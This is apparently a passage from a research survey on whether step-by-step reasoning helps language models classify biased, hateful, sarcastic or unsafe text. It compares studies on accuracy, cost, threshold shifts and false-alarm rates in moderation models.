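The experiments on hate speech, partisan news and stereotypes mostly compared a few prompts on one kind of text. Broader studies vary the task, the model or the amount of reasoning, so they better show when reasoning is worth using. The gains are large and dependable on problems that need calculation, but bias classification rarely needs it. On classification tasks, reasoning helps most when a model's direct answers are poor, and it helps more with implied meanings and fine distinctions than with plain texts. None of these studies is mainly about bias labels, so their results apply only partly to bias classification.

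### Calculation and everything else

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared reasoning before answering with answering directly, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

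They split such problems into planning, which turns the question into equations or rules, and execution, which works through them, and found that reasoning mainly improved execution. Labeling bias involves little execution. In the sentence about the new hire whose emails someone prints out, the hard part is noticing that "so" connects his age to email. Once a model has noticed this, it has nothing left to calculate. If this account is right, reasoning should improve bias labels only slightly.

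The evidence for that prediction is indirect. Sprague and colleagues' datasets cover areas such as commonsense, reading comprehension and expert knowledge, and do not focus on labelling hostile or partisan text. An average gain of 0.7 points could also combine larger gains on some tasks with losses on others. On the exam questions without mathematics, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that indicated when reasoning would help.

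### Irony and sarcasm

In TextReasoningBench, Guo and colleagues tested nine models on five classification datasets, covering news topics, question types, sentiment in film reviews, irony in tweets and sarcasm in tweets. Every strategy used the same short instruction, with no definitions and, in the main tests, no examples. The reasoning prompts added "Let's think step by step". The team ran each combination of model, dataset and strategy five times and averaged the scores.

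Detecting irony and sarcasm is the closest of these tasks to bias classification, because the reader has to infer something the text doesn't state. The table gives macro-F1 for direct labelling and for labelling after ordinary reasoning. The first four models are small and the other five are large.

| Model | Irony: direct | Irony: reasoning first | Sarcasm: direct | Sarcasm: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
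| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.4 | 60.1 | 28.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 79.0 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 62.5 |

Reasoning helped four models and hurt five on irony. It helped seven on sarcasm, but four of those gained less than a point. Three of the five large models did worse on irony with reasoning, even though Guo and colleagues describe the gains from ordinary reasoning on large models as consistent, typically 1% to 3%.

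The small models' direct scores on irony ranged from 40 to 70, but with reasoning all four scored between 60 and 66. On sarcasm, the range narrowed from 29 to 62 without reasoning to 47 to 53 with it. Qwen3 8B's gain of 22 points on irony and Llama's loss of 8 therefore reflect different starting points more than different skill at reasoning. Qwen3 8B and Gemma started low mainly because they flagged far too many tweets. A team that sees a large gain from reasoning on its own bias labels should check whether the direct prompt was also giving one label far too often.

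Labelled examples can correct such answers too. With four examples, Qwen3 8B's direct score on irony rose from 44.0 to 60.7, and its score with reasoning rose from 66.1 to 78.2, so examples and reasoning each helped. Without examples, GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from reasoning, but with four, reasoning raised its irony score from 86.7 to 89.2. But in Gerritsen's small test on abusive tweets, examples removed the advantage of explaining.

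These results probably apply best to veiled remarks. In one example, reasoning corrected the model's answer on the tweet "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers", where the reader has to notice that the sympathy is mocking. Jokes that depend on a stereotype require a similar inference, plus knowledge of how people see the group. The people who wrote the sarcastic tweets labelled them by what they meant, whereas hate speech labels usually record what readers thought. Better reasoning about a writer's intention therefore won't necessarily bring a model closer to the hate speech labels.

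### Fine distinctions between emotions

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes in seven open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used film reviews with two labels, product reviews with five, and social media comments with 27 emotions. They tested each model with no examples and with several different numbers of examples. The table shows the published differences in F1, averaged across the seven models.

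| Task | Average change without examples | Average change with the best number of examples | Comparisons in which thinking helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | +0.5 | −0.3 | 9 of 14 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | +0.5 | −3.0 | 6 of 14 |
| Comments, 27 emotions | +4.3 | +3.4 | 12 of 14 |

Thinking helped with emotions in six of seven models, both with and without examples. The exception was the smallest model, Granite 3.3 2B, which lost 6.1 points without examples. Magistral 24B gained the most, 16 points, and its score of 22.0 without thinking was by far the lowest. As with irony, a poor score without thinking left the most room for improvement.

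Huang and Wang also report a much larger loss of 19.9 points on film reviews, but it comes from comparing two models. Without examples, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 97.9. With examples both scored 99.3, so R1 can tell a good review from a bad one. A formatting problem might explain its low score without examples. Huang and Wang attribute losses on simple tasks to too much deliberation. For example, a model may dwell on a weak subplot in a clearly favourable review and occasionally reach the wrong verdict.

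They conclude that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of labels grows. The film reviews are a weak test of this because most models already scored above 95 and had little room to improve. Irony has only two labels, yet reasoning changed some models' scores by 20 points. In Cheng and colleagues' work on gender bias in Chinese, reasoning helped more with deciding whether a sentence was biased than with sorting biased sentences into three types. How useful reasoning is seems to depend more on how fine the distinction is than on the number of labels. Telling annoyance from anger, or a hateful post from a merely offensive one, depends on details that a quick reading may miss. A post full of slurs, like a review that calls a film wonderful, is easier to classify on a quick reading.

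In both modes, the prompt asked for a label followed by a short explanation. The figures therefore compare this format with and without thinking beforehand, which limits what they show about direct labelling.

### Why another test on emotions found no gain

Chochlakis and colleagues, whose experiment with shuffled examples suggested that larger models largely ignore the reasoning in a prompt, also compared accuracy with and without reasoning. Reasoning sharply improved the smallest model's accuracy on emotions, but otherwise it helped little on emotions and not at all on moral values. These results seem to conflict with Huang and Wang's, although both studies took their emotion data from GoEmotions.

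The two studies drew their texts from the same source but set different tasks. Chochlakis and colleagues merged 27 emotions into seven groups, which probably removed many of the fine distinctions that thinking helps with, such as the one between annoyance and anger. Their models also had to find every label for a text, while Huang and Wang kept only texts with a single label, which are probably clearer.

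The studies also differed in how the models reasoned. Chochlakis and colleagues used ordinary models and always included examples, 5 or 15 when the examples came with an expert's reasoning and 5 to 45 when they had only labels. Their models had to imitate the expert's way of explaining emotions. Huang and Wang's models had been trained to reason before answering, and the explanations in their examples were left blank. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study varied them one at a time.

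These findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Chochlakis and colleagues used 100 texts per dataset, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. An average gain of four points, as in Huang and Wang's study, would be hard to detect. The results from Chochlakis and colleagues rule out a large benefit for the stronger models, but not a modest one.

The result on moral values is more discouraging for bias classification because the models struggled to identify the few posts with moral labels, and hate speech on an ordinary platform is also rare and contested. Reasoning helped more with sarcasm than with moral values, perhaps partly because writers labelled their own sarcastic tweets, while annotators had to judge whether someone else's post concerned loyalty or fairness.

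### Stronger models and built-in thinking

Ordinary step-by-step prompting affects large models less than small ones. In Guo and colleagues' irony and sarcasm tests, it changed small models' scores by −10 to +22 points and large models' scores by −5 to +7. The score of GPT-5.2, the strongest model, barely changed. But size doesn't reliably predict whether the prompting helps or hurts. The smallest model gained most in Chochlakis and colleagues' emotion test and lost most in Huang and Wang's.

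Some large models may have gained little because they were already reasoning in the direct condition. Guo and colleagues publish an efficiency score, macro-F1 divided by tokens used, so dividing macro-F1 by that score gives the token count. For sarcasm under the direct prompt, this gives about 560 tokens per tweet for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 63 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A short prompt and a one-word answer can't account for 560 tokens, so Gemini was probably reasoning before its "direct" answers. This would explain why asking it to reason didn't help.

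Models may still reason when thinking is switched off, so results for "thinking off" may include some reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep thinking when told not to, treats the official off switch as the mildest of four methods for preventing it. The next two also tell the model not to explain or reason. The strictest starts the reply with "The answer is" and leaves the model to complete it.

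The most recent comparison in leading commercial and open models concerns moral judgments. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, such as runaway-trolley dilemmas and cases about predictive policing. Each model judged every scenario three times with thinking mode on and three times with it off, or at the lowest available setting for Gemini. Madur compared the majority verdicts.

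| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Thinking changed few verdicts, and some of those changes are probably chance, since even within one mode a model's three answers differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. With thinking on, Claude's 33 tokens amount to only a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are little evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

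The scenarios have no correct answers, so Madur could measure change and agreement but not accuracy. Without thinking, the five models all agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs on the 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, while four of the 79 became split. Selection could partly explain both shifts. Models tend to disagree less on a second test of scenarios chosen because they disagreed on the first, and any change on scenarios chosen for perfect agreement has to be toward disagreement. A second run without thinking would have shown how large this effect is. Madur notes that the increase in agreement would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

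One part of the test is directly relevant to prejudice. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as the person's religion or nationality. Without thinking, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 in two each. With thinking, each model was inconsistent in one set. This consistency would be valuable in moderation, where a verdict shouldn't change merely because a post names a different group. But the improvement amounts to four sets across the three models, and confirming it for hate speech would take hundreds of matched posts.

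### Moderation models that apply a written policy

Companies also train models specifically for moderation, and some of these can write reasoning before the verdict. Tests of these models avoid one weakness of the prompt comparisons, because the models have been trained to answer in the required form.

The cleanest experiment is in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), which trained the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways on the same 127,465 examples. One version learned to write reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na sampled new reasoning for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. An even smaller model of a different type, which outputs labels rather than text, scored 82.90 using roughly a hundredth of the compute.

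The tests covered harmful requests to chatbots, harmful replies and refusals. Na acknowledges that these tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. A one-billion-parameter model may also write reasoning too weak to help, although a three-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the same data reached only 82.50.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) found the same with a larger model and changing rules. Their four-billion-parameter model reads a policy supplied by the operator, who can turn reasoning on or off. On tests with custom policies, average F1 was 0.85 both with and without reasoning. They recommend direct labels for fast filtering and reasoning for audits, where a person needs to see how the model applied the policy.

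Reasoning seems most likely to help when a policy differs from what the model learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, argues that a direct judgment is reliable enough for most routine content, and reserves slow rule-by-rule checking for changed policies and for risks that the content only implies. Under changing policies, its slow mode reached an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model without SingGuard's moderation training, so the difference combines the effects of training and reasoning.

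OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) has a similar limitation. It describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models trained to reason from a written policy. On a test that required the right label under several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. Both are reasoning models, so the improvement shows the value of training a model to apply policies. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but the report doesn't give classification scores for each level. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for highly nuanced subjects, for developers with too few samples to train a classifier, and for cases where explained labels matter more than speed.

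None of these evaluations isolates the effect of reasoning on hate speech or discrimination. Moderation policies cover so many other categories that an average score can easily hide this effect. For instance, a list of unsafe categories in *DynaGuard* (2025) has 24 entries, including malware and copyright, and only one is "Hate/Identity Hate". Scores were about even with and without reasoning, and this probably also holds for overt hate speech. It may not hold for veiled prejudice, which may be more like irony than like a request for malware.

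### Longer reasoning and branching

Guo and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning is better. They compared ordinary reasoning with one much longer reasoning text, a majority vote over several reasoning texts, and branching strategies. In tree of thought, the model writes several possible next steps, pursues the promising ones and can go back to try others. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over all five datasets and the average number of tokens used per dataset. The token count for Qwen3 8B's longer reasoning is inferred from its efficiency scores.

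| Strategy | GPT-5.2: tokens | GPT-5.2: macro-F1 | Qwen3 8B: tokens | Qwen3 8B: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82,000 | 87.3 | 72,000 | 65.8 |
| Reasoning first | 170,000 | 87.1 | 124,000 | 73.9 |
| Longer reasoning | 299,000 | 89.0 | 278,000 | 78.3 |
| Majority vote | 1,058,000 | 87.7 | 582,000 | 78.0 |
| Tree of thought | 1,405,000 | 88.0 | 2,192,000 | 69.4 |

Scores don't rise steadily with token count. Guo and colleagues interpret Qwen3 8B's decline at the bottom of the table as overthinking, but the methods in the table differ in both the length and the structure of their reasoning. A majority vote, for example, uses more tokens because it collects several texts, each of which can be short. Comparing ordinary with longer reasoning is a better test of length, and in that comparison longer reasoning scored higher for both models.

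Longer reasoning also did better than ordinary reasoning on irony and sarcasm, the tasks most like veiled bias. Guo and colleagues tested six models, and five of them improved on each task. Kimi K2 improved most, from 70.8 to 80.1 on irony and from 57.2 to 68.9 on sarcasm. Compared with direct labelling, longer reasoning helped three of the five large models on both tasks, by 2 to 13 points, and slightly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max. Tests that use only a brief "think step by step" prompt may therefore understate how much reasoning can help with implied meanings. The longest texts in this test were about 2,000 tokens, so the results don't show whether even longer reasoning would do harm.

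Branching methods such as tree of thought are riskier. On news topics, tree of thought cut GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 from 82.8 to 48.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 81.5 to 65.4, though GPT-5.2 lost less than a point. Exploring alternatives can lead a model to choose a weaker label when the obvious one is right. In one example, the direct answer correctly classified a report that an Indian state was introducing wireless broadband as science and technology, but tree of thought changed the label to world news.

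On irony and sarcasm, though, tree of thought gave Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini their best scores. Qwen3 8B reached 78.7 on irony, compared with 66.1 with ordinary reasoning. Similarly, explanations helped the FAID system classify toxic comments when the target was hidden but hurt when it was plain. Most posts on a platform are plain, so a strategy that works well on veiled remarks could still lower overall accuracy if the platform used it on every post.

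### What the extra tokens buy

Guo and colleagues found that many strategies, including majority voting and tree of thought, use 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct labelling. GPT-5.2's results on sarcasm illustrate the possible cost. Suppose a platform labels a million posts as short as these tweets, pays $5 per million tokens, and gets the same accuracy as in the test.

| Strategy | Tokens per post | Total cost | Accuracy | Extra cost per additional correct label |
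|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95 | $475 | 82.8% | – |
| Reasoning first | 208 | $1,040 | 82.9% | 40 cents |
| Longer reasoning | 439 | $2,195 | 86.5% | 5 cents |
| Majority vote | 1,500 | $7,500 | 83.7% | 76 cents |

Longer reasoning costs $1,720 more ($2,195 − $475). It raises accuracy by 3.7 points, so about 37,000 more posts are labeled correctly, at about 5 cents each. Ordinary reasoning costs less than longer reasoning but raises accuracy by only 0.14 points, which is two of the 1,400 test tweets and could easily be chance. Real prices would usually widen the cost gaps, because providers tend to charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

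Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give direct labelling and reasoning the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts. With the computation needed for one longer reasoning text, the platform could ask GPT-5.2 directly four times with different wordings and take the most common label. Guo and colleagues did not test this, so repeated direct prompts might provide some of the advantage of longer reasoning.

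Delay can matter more than cost when a post is held until it is classified. In Huang and Wang's comparisons, models took 1 to 54 times as long to answer with thinking as without it. The slowdown was greatest for Magistral on the 27 emotions, where thinking also helped most.

OpenAI limits both the expense and the delay by using smaller, faster classifiers to select content for its internal reasoning model, which it sometimes runs in the background so that users don't wait. In the example above, a platform could label every post directly and send a tenth of them for longer reasoning. The second step would cost 100,000 × 439 × $5 / 1,000,000 ≈ $220, for a total of about $695 instead of $2,195. If the platform chose that tenth at random, it would get only a tenth of the improvement. To do better, it needs a first pass that flags its own doubtful labels.

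## False alarms and missed cases

Accuracy and F1 both combine two kinds of mistake, flagging harmless texts and missing biased ones. Asking a model to reason first often makes it more or less likely to flag any text, whether biased or harmless, so one kind of mistake becomes rarer and the other more common. The score can then change by ten points or more even if the model is no better at telling biased texts from harmless ones. When false alarms had to be very rare, reasoning made detectors of unsafe content worse in the most thorough test so far, though that test did not score bias separately.

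### How a threshold shift changes the score

A model gives each text a score, such as the probability it assigns to "yes", and flags the text if the score is above a decision threshold. Suppose two stereotyped texts score 0.45 and 0.70, and three harmless ones score 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the model catches one stereotyped text, misses the other and raises no false alarms.

Suppose that reasoning adds 0.15 to every score. The model catches both stereotyped texts but also flags the harmless one that rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The order of the five texts stays the same, and lowering the threshold to 0.35 would have produced the same labels without reasoning. At the original threshold, accuracy is four out of five with or without reasoning, but as with GPT-3.5 on HateCheck, a different mix of texts would change the comparison.

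Reasoning improves separation only if it raises the scores of stereotyped texts relative to those of harmless ones. To check this, researchers need the scores themselves, or at least separate counts of hits and false alarms, but many prompt comparisons in this field include neither.

### Sarcasm scores taken apart

Sometimes the counts can be worked out afterwards. For the sarcasm set iSarcasmEval, on which reasoning helped Gemma 3 4B and hurt Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1 but not hits and false alarms. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, give the missing piece: the English test set they built has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. If a model flags h of the sarcastic texts and f of the others, then

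accuracy = (h + 1,200 − f) / 1,400

F1 for "sarcastic" = 2h / (h + f + 200)

F1 for "not sarcastic" = 2 × (1,200 − f) / (2,600 − h − f)

Macro-F1 is the average of the last two, which leaves two equations with two unknowns, h and f. For example, Llama's direct accuracy of 77.50% means 315 errors, so f equals h + 115. Its macro-F1 of 62.14 then means h is about 97 and f is about 212. The last three columns of the table are estimates calculated this way, not figures from the study.

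| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sarcastic texts flagged (of 200) | Other texts flagged (of 1,200) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, direct | 28.55% | 28.55 | 194–200 | 994–1,000 | 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B, reasoning first | 50.12% | 47.30 | 189 | 687 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 77.50% | 62.14 | 97 | 212 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | 56.17% | 52.21 | 192 | 605 | 50% |
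| Qwen3 8B, direct | 32.07% | 31.97 | 197 | 948 | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning first | 58.57% | 52.99 | 169 | 549 | 46% |

With reasoning, hits and false alarms rose or fell together in all three models. Under the direct prompt, Gemma and Qwen3 flagged more than 80% of all texts as sarcastic, while Llama flagged 22%. With reasoning, all three flagged between 51% and 63%, which is why their scores were close together. This was still far too many, since only 14% of the texts were sarcastic. Even after its large improvement, Gemma's macro-F1 was only about one point above the 46.2 that a program would score by never flagging anything.

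Reasoning first roughly doubled the share of sarcastic texts that Llama caught, but nearly tripled its false alarms. Because six in seven texts were not sarcastic, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches and the score fell. On a set with equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic texts, the same rates would give an accuracy of 65% for direct labelling and 73% for reasoning first.

These numbers suggest a threshold shift but don't prove one. Each prompt gives a single pair of rates, and both of Llama's pairs could come from the same set of scores cut at two different thresholds. But the models may also have become better at separating the two classes. Gemma made about 300 fewer false alarms and lost at most 11 hits, while a stricter threshold alone would usually lose more hits for the same reduction in false alarms. The average of the two classes' accuracies also rose in all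 three models, from 58% to 69% for Gemma, though a threshold shift alone can raise that average if the old threshold was extreme.

The counts are approximate because the published scores are averages over five runs and some are inconsistent. For example, Gemma's tree-of-thought scores on the same set would be impossible if every answer were a valid label, so some of its answers were probably unreadable.

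A researcher with access to the model could test whether reasoning helped Llama separate sarcastic texts from the rest or only made it flag more texts. They would measure the probability of "sarcastic" under the direct prompt and lower the threshold until Llama flags 57% of texts, as it did with reasoning. If it then catches about 192 of the 200 sarcastic texts, reasoning did no more than a lower threshold would. If it catches far fewer, reasoning improved separation even though macro-F1 fell.

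### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) made this kind of measurement for two other tasks in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple. In safety detection, a model decides whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decides whether an answer keeps to the documents supplied with the question. Bias is only one of the many kinds of harm that "unsafe" covers, and the study does not report results for it separately.

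With reasoning off, the team supplied the beginning of the answer, up to the label, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at that point. With reasoning on, they let the model write its reasoning first, then did the same. These probabilities gave every text a score, so the team could set the threshold anywhere. To find recall at a 1% false positive rate, they raised the threshold until no more than 1% of the safe texts scored above it, then counted the unsafe texts still above it.

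The most striking result comes from Llama 3 8B after training on about 128,000 safety examples that include written reasoning. The figures are averages over nine sets of test results.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
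| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it measures how well the scores separate the two groups, whatever the threshold. Here reasoning raised accuracy by almost four points but slightly lowered AUROC, so some of the extra accuracy may come from where the default threshold fell.

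Suppose these rates held on a platform with a million posts, 5% of them unsafe. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning would catch about 38,000 of the 50,000 unsafe posts, but it would also flag about 145,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 15.3%. If the platform allowed only 1% of harmless posts to be flagged, or 9,500, the model would catch 6,900 unsafe posts with reasoning and 20,000 without. Na found no difference in F1 between guard models with and without reasoning, but a comparison of F1 at one threshold could not have shown this gap at a low false positive rate.

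Reasoning lowered recall at 1% in all 19 average results that Chegini and colleagues give for various models, by about 1 to 26 points. Nine of the results are for safety and ten for hallucinations. Among the models trained to reason, recall on safety fell from 31.7% to 8.1% for QwQ-32B and from 39.9% to 22.3% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning affected accuracy on safety less consistently, with QwQ gaining 0.2 points and DeepSeek-R1 losing 1.7.

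Reasoning helped more with hallucination detection than with safety, raising AUROC in seven of the ten hallucination results and two of the nine safety results. The biggest gains came on questions about financial documents, where QwQ's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and on a reading test that requires reasoning over several facts, where it rose from 55% to 80%. This fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that reasoning mainly helps a model carry out explicit steps. Most bias labels are more like the safety task, so the safety results are probably a better guide to how reasoning would affect bias classification.

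Results on some datasets differed sharply from the average. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ's recall at 1% was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. It made very few false alarms on that set, so a strict threshold lowered its recall only slightly. For the trained safety model, reasoning did worst on replies from XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, where recall at 1% was 78.2% without reasoning and zero with it.

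Reasoning does not always produce more false alarms at the default threshold. Without safety training, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and introduced 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms. Yet the model's average accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. If the accuracy scores cover the same texts as the false-alarm counts, the model must have missed many more unsafe texts, which is again consistent with a threshold shift.

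### Why the errors become hard to filter out

The loss at strict thresholds comes from high-confidence errors. Without reasoning, the trained safety model gave many texts scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes were mostly in that range. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of texts it misclassified.

Chegini and colleagues traced how false alarms develop by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe". In one case, a harmless request started at 9% and ended at 99%. The average probability across the false alarms rose steadily towards 100%. Some rise was inevitable, because the average included only texts that the model ended up flagging, so any that started low had to rise. But this doesn't explain why the probability so often came close to 100%, since 60% would also have been enough for a flag.

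This probably happens because the model treats what it has written as fact, as it did with the new hire's invented preference for paper. The final probability then reflects how well the label fits the reasoning and leaves out much of the original doubt about the text.

Extreme scores cause problems only when safe texts get some of the highest scores. If reasoning made every score more extreme but kept the texts in the same order, a stricter threshold would recover the same labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 safe texts and a 1% limit on false alarms, which allows ten. If 30 safe texts score above 0.99 after reasoning, the threshold has to rise above 0.99 to exclude 20 of them, and most of the unsafe texts fall below it too. If those 30 texts had scored 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 would have excluded them all and still flagged the clearly unsafe texts.

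### Combining the two scores

The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. On the COVID-19 questions, this gave QwQ a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, better than either mode alone. Averaging helped less on safety but was still useful. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, had an accuracy of 80.5% without reasoning, 81.8% with it and 82.2% with the average. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 36.1%, 24.1% and 33.0%, respectively. Averaging therefore kept the accuracy gain and most of the recall, and it takes little more compute than reasoning alone because a direct label needs few tokens.

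Telling the model to be cautious helped less. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain. When that percentage was 90%, QwQ's recall with reasoning on one set of chatbot requests rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct labelling generally still did better at the strict threshold.

Both remedies require access to label probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. The alternative is to ask the model to output a confidence score from 0 to 100, but this worked badly at strict thresholds. With these scores, reasoning raised QwQ's average recall at 1% from a very poor 10.0% to 15.5%, whereas with label probabilities in the same test, recall was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Recall from the confidence scores was zero on several datasets, probably because models output only a few distinct scores, so many texts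 share the top score and no threshold can separate them.

### Swearing without hate, and hate without swearing

A model can raise a false alarm by mistaking profanity for hate. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted texts by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity, then asked models only whether each text was hateful. For example, complaining that "the fucking train is late again" is profane but harmless, while "There is no place for homosexuals in Namibia" is hateful but contains no profanity.

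Researchers tested four open models, with and without reasoning, on REACT, a collection of texts in several languages about groups such as LGBTQ people and Russian speakers in Ukraine. The table shows the share of texts each model labelled correctly when the prompt contained no examples, averaged over five target groups.

| Model | Polite but hateful: direct | Polite but hateful: reasoning first | Profane but harmless: direct | Profane but harmless: reasoning first |
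|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 69% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 65% | 88% | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 53% | 83% | 89% |

Reasoning did not make any of the four models better at both catching polite hate and avoiding false alarms over swearing. Llama and Qwen3 8B caught more polite hate but raised more false alarms, while Qwen3 14B and Gemma did the opposite. Texts that were both hateful and profane followed the same pattern, with Llama's accuracy rising from 81% to 89% and Gemma's falling from 96% to 73%. So here, too, reasoning seems to have shifted each model's threshold for labeling text hateful more than it improved the model's ability to distinguish rudeness from hate.

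Whether reasoning made a model stricter or more lenient also depended on the rest of the prompt. Reasoning made Llama miss less polite hate when the prompt had no labelled examples, but more when it had them, cutting its accuracy from 84% to 76%. With examples, all four models missed more polite hate when they reasoned. A platform therefore can't assume that reasoning will shift its model in a particular direction, and has to count false alarms and missed cases with the exact prompt it plans to use.

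The wording of the reasoning prompt may have contributed to these errors. Its instructions were to check first for profanity or offensive language, and then to decide whether the text was hateful. That order could draw the models' attention to the cue that misleads them, and a prompt that began with whom the text targets might have worked better. Some averages are also based on few texts. For one of the five groups, the scores are consistent with a set of only 14 profane but harmless texts.

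Ye and colleagues also edited texts from HateCheck to test the effect of swear words. When they added a general swear word to the end of harmless English texts, accuracy dropped considerably, especially in the larger models. Reasoning reduced this drop in larger models but often increased it in smaller ones. When they masked the swear words in harmless texts, false alarms almost disappeared. Llama Guard 3, a model trained for moderation, was less affected by either change, so training may address this problem more reliably than a reasoning prompt.

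### Quoted hate and invented context

People often repeat hate speech when they argue against it, and a model that reacts to the repeated words will flag their replies. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied replies such as "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The writer mentions the stereotype without using it to make a claim about Jews. GPT-4, restricted to single-letter answers, wrongly labelled 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. The reported percentages suggest a sample of 90 replies, which would mean about eight were mislabelled.

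The models also answered a separate question about whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it got that question wrong and 4.5% when it got it right. Some replies may be harder to understand, which would produce the same pattern, but prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced the errors. Asking whether the writer uses a hateful phrase or only mentions it is therefore a promising step to include in a structured prompt.

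Similar questions helped models detect antisemitism. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave eight open models 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. Their guided prompt asked the models to look for sarcasm, criticism, quotation and news reporting, to decide whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to judge the author's stance towards Jews. With a majority vote over 30 runs, this prompt raised F1 by 3 to 13 points over "Let's think step by step". The simpler prompts also let the models write freely before labelling, so this result compares structured steps with free reasoning, not with direct labelling.

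Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The questions about sarcasm and criticism, about promotion or awareness, and about stance mattered most. The instruction to compare the post with the official definition seemed to do more harm than good in most models. Because the researchers report F1, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms and how much from fewer misses.

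They also examined 260 posts that all eight models had got wrong in the same way. Offensive tone or stereotyped language accounted for 28% of the errors, mostly false alarms. Quotations or news reports accounted for 25%, mostly misses. Models flagged a baseball fan's post about a giveaway in honour of the player Kiké Hernández because his misspelt name matched a slur. Some misses occurred because the models had less context than the annotators, who could open links and look at images and replies. For some posts, the models' explanations included reasonable requests for more context.

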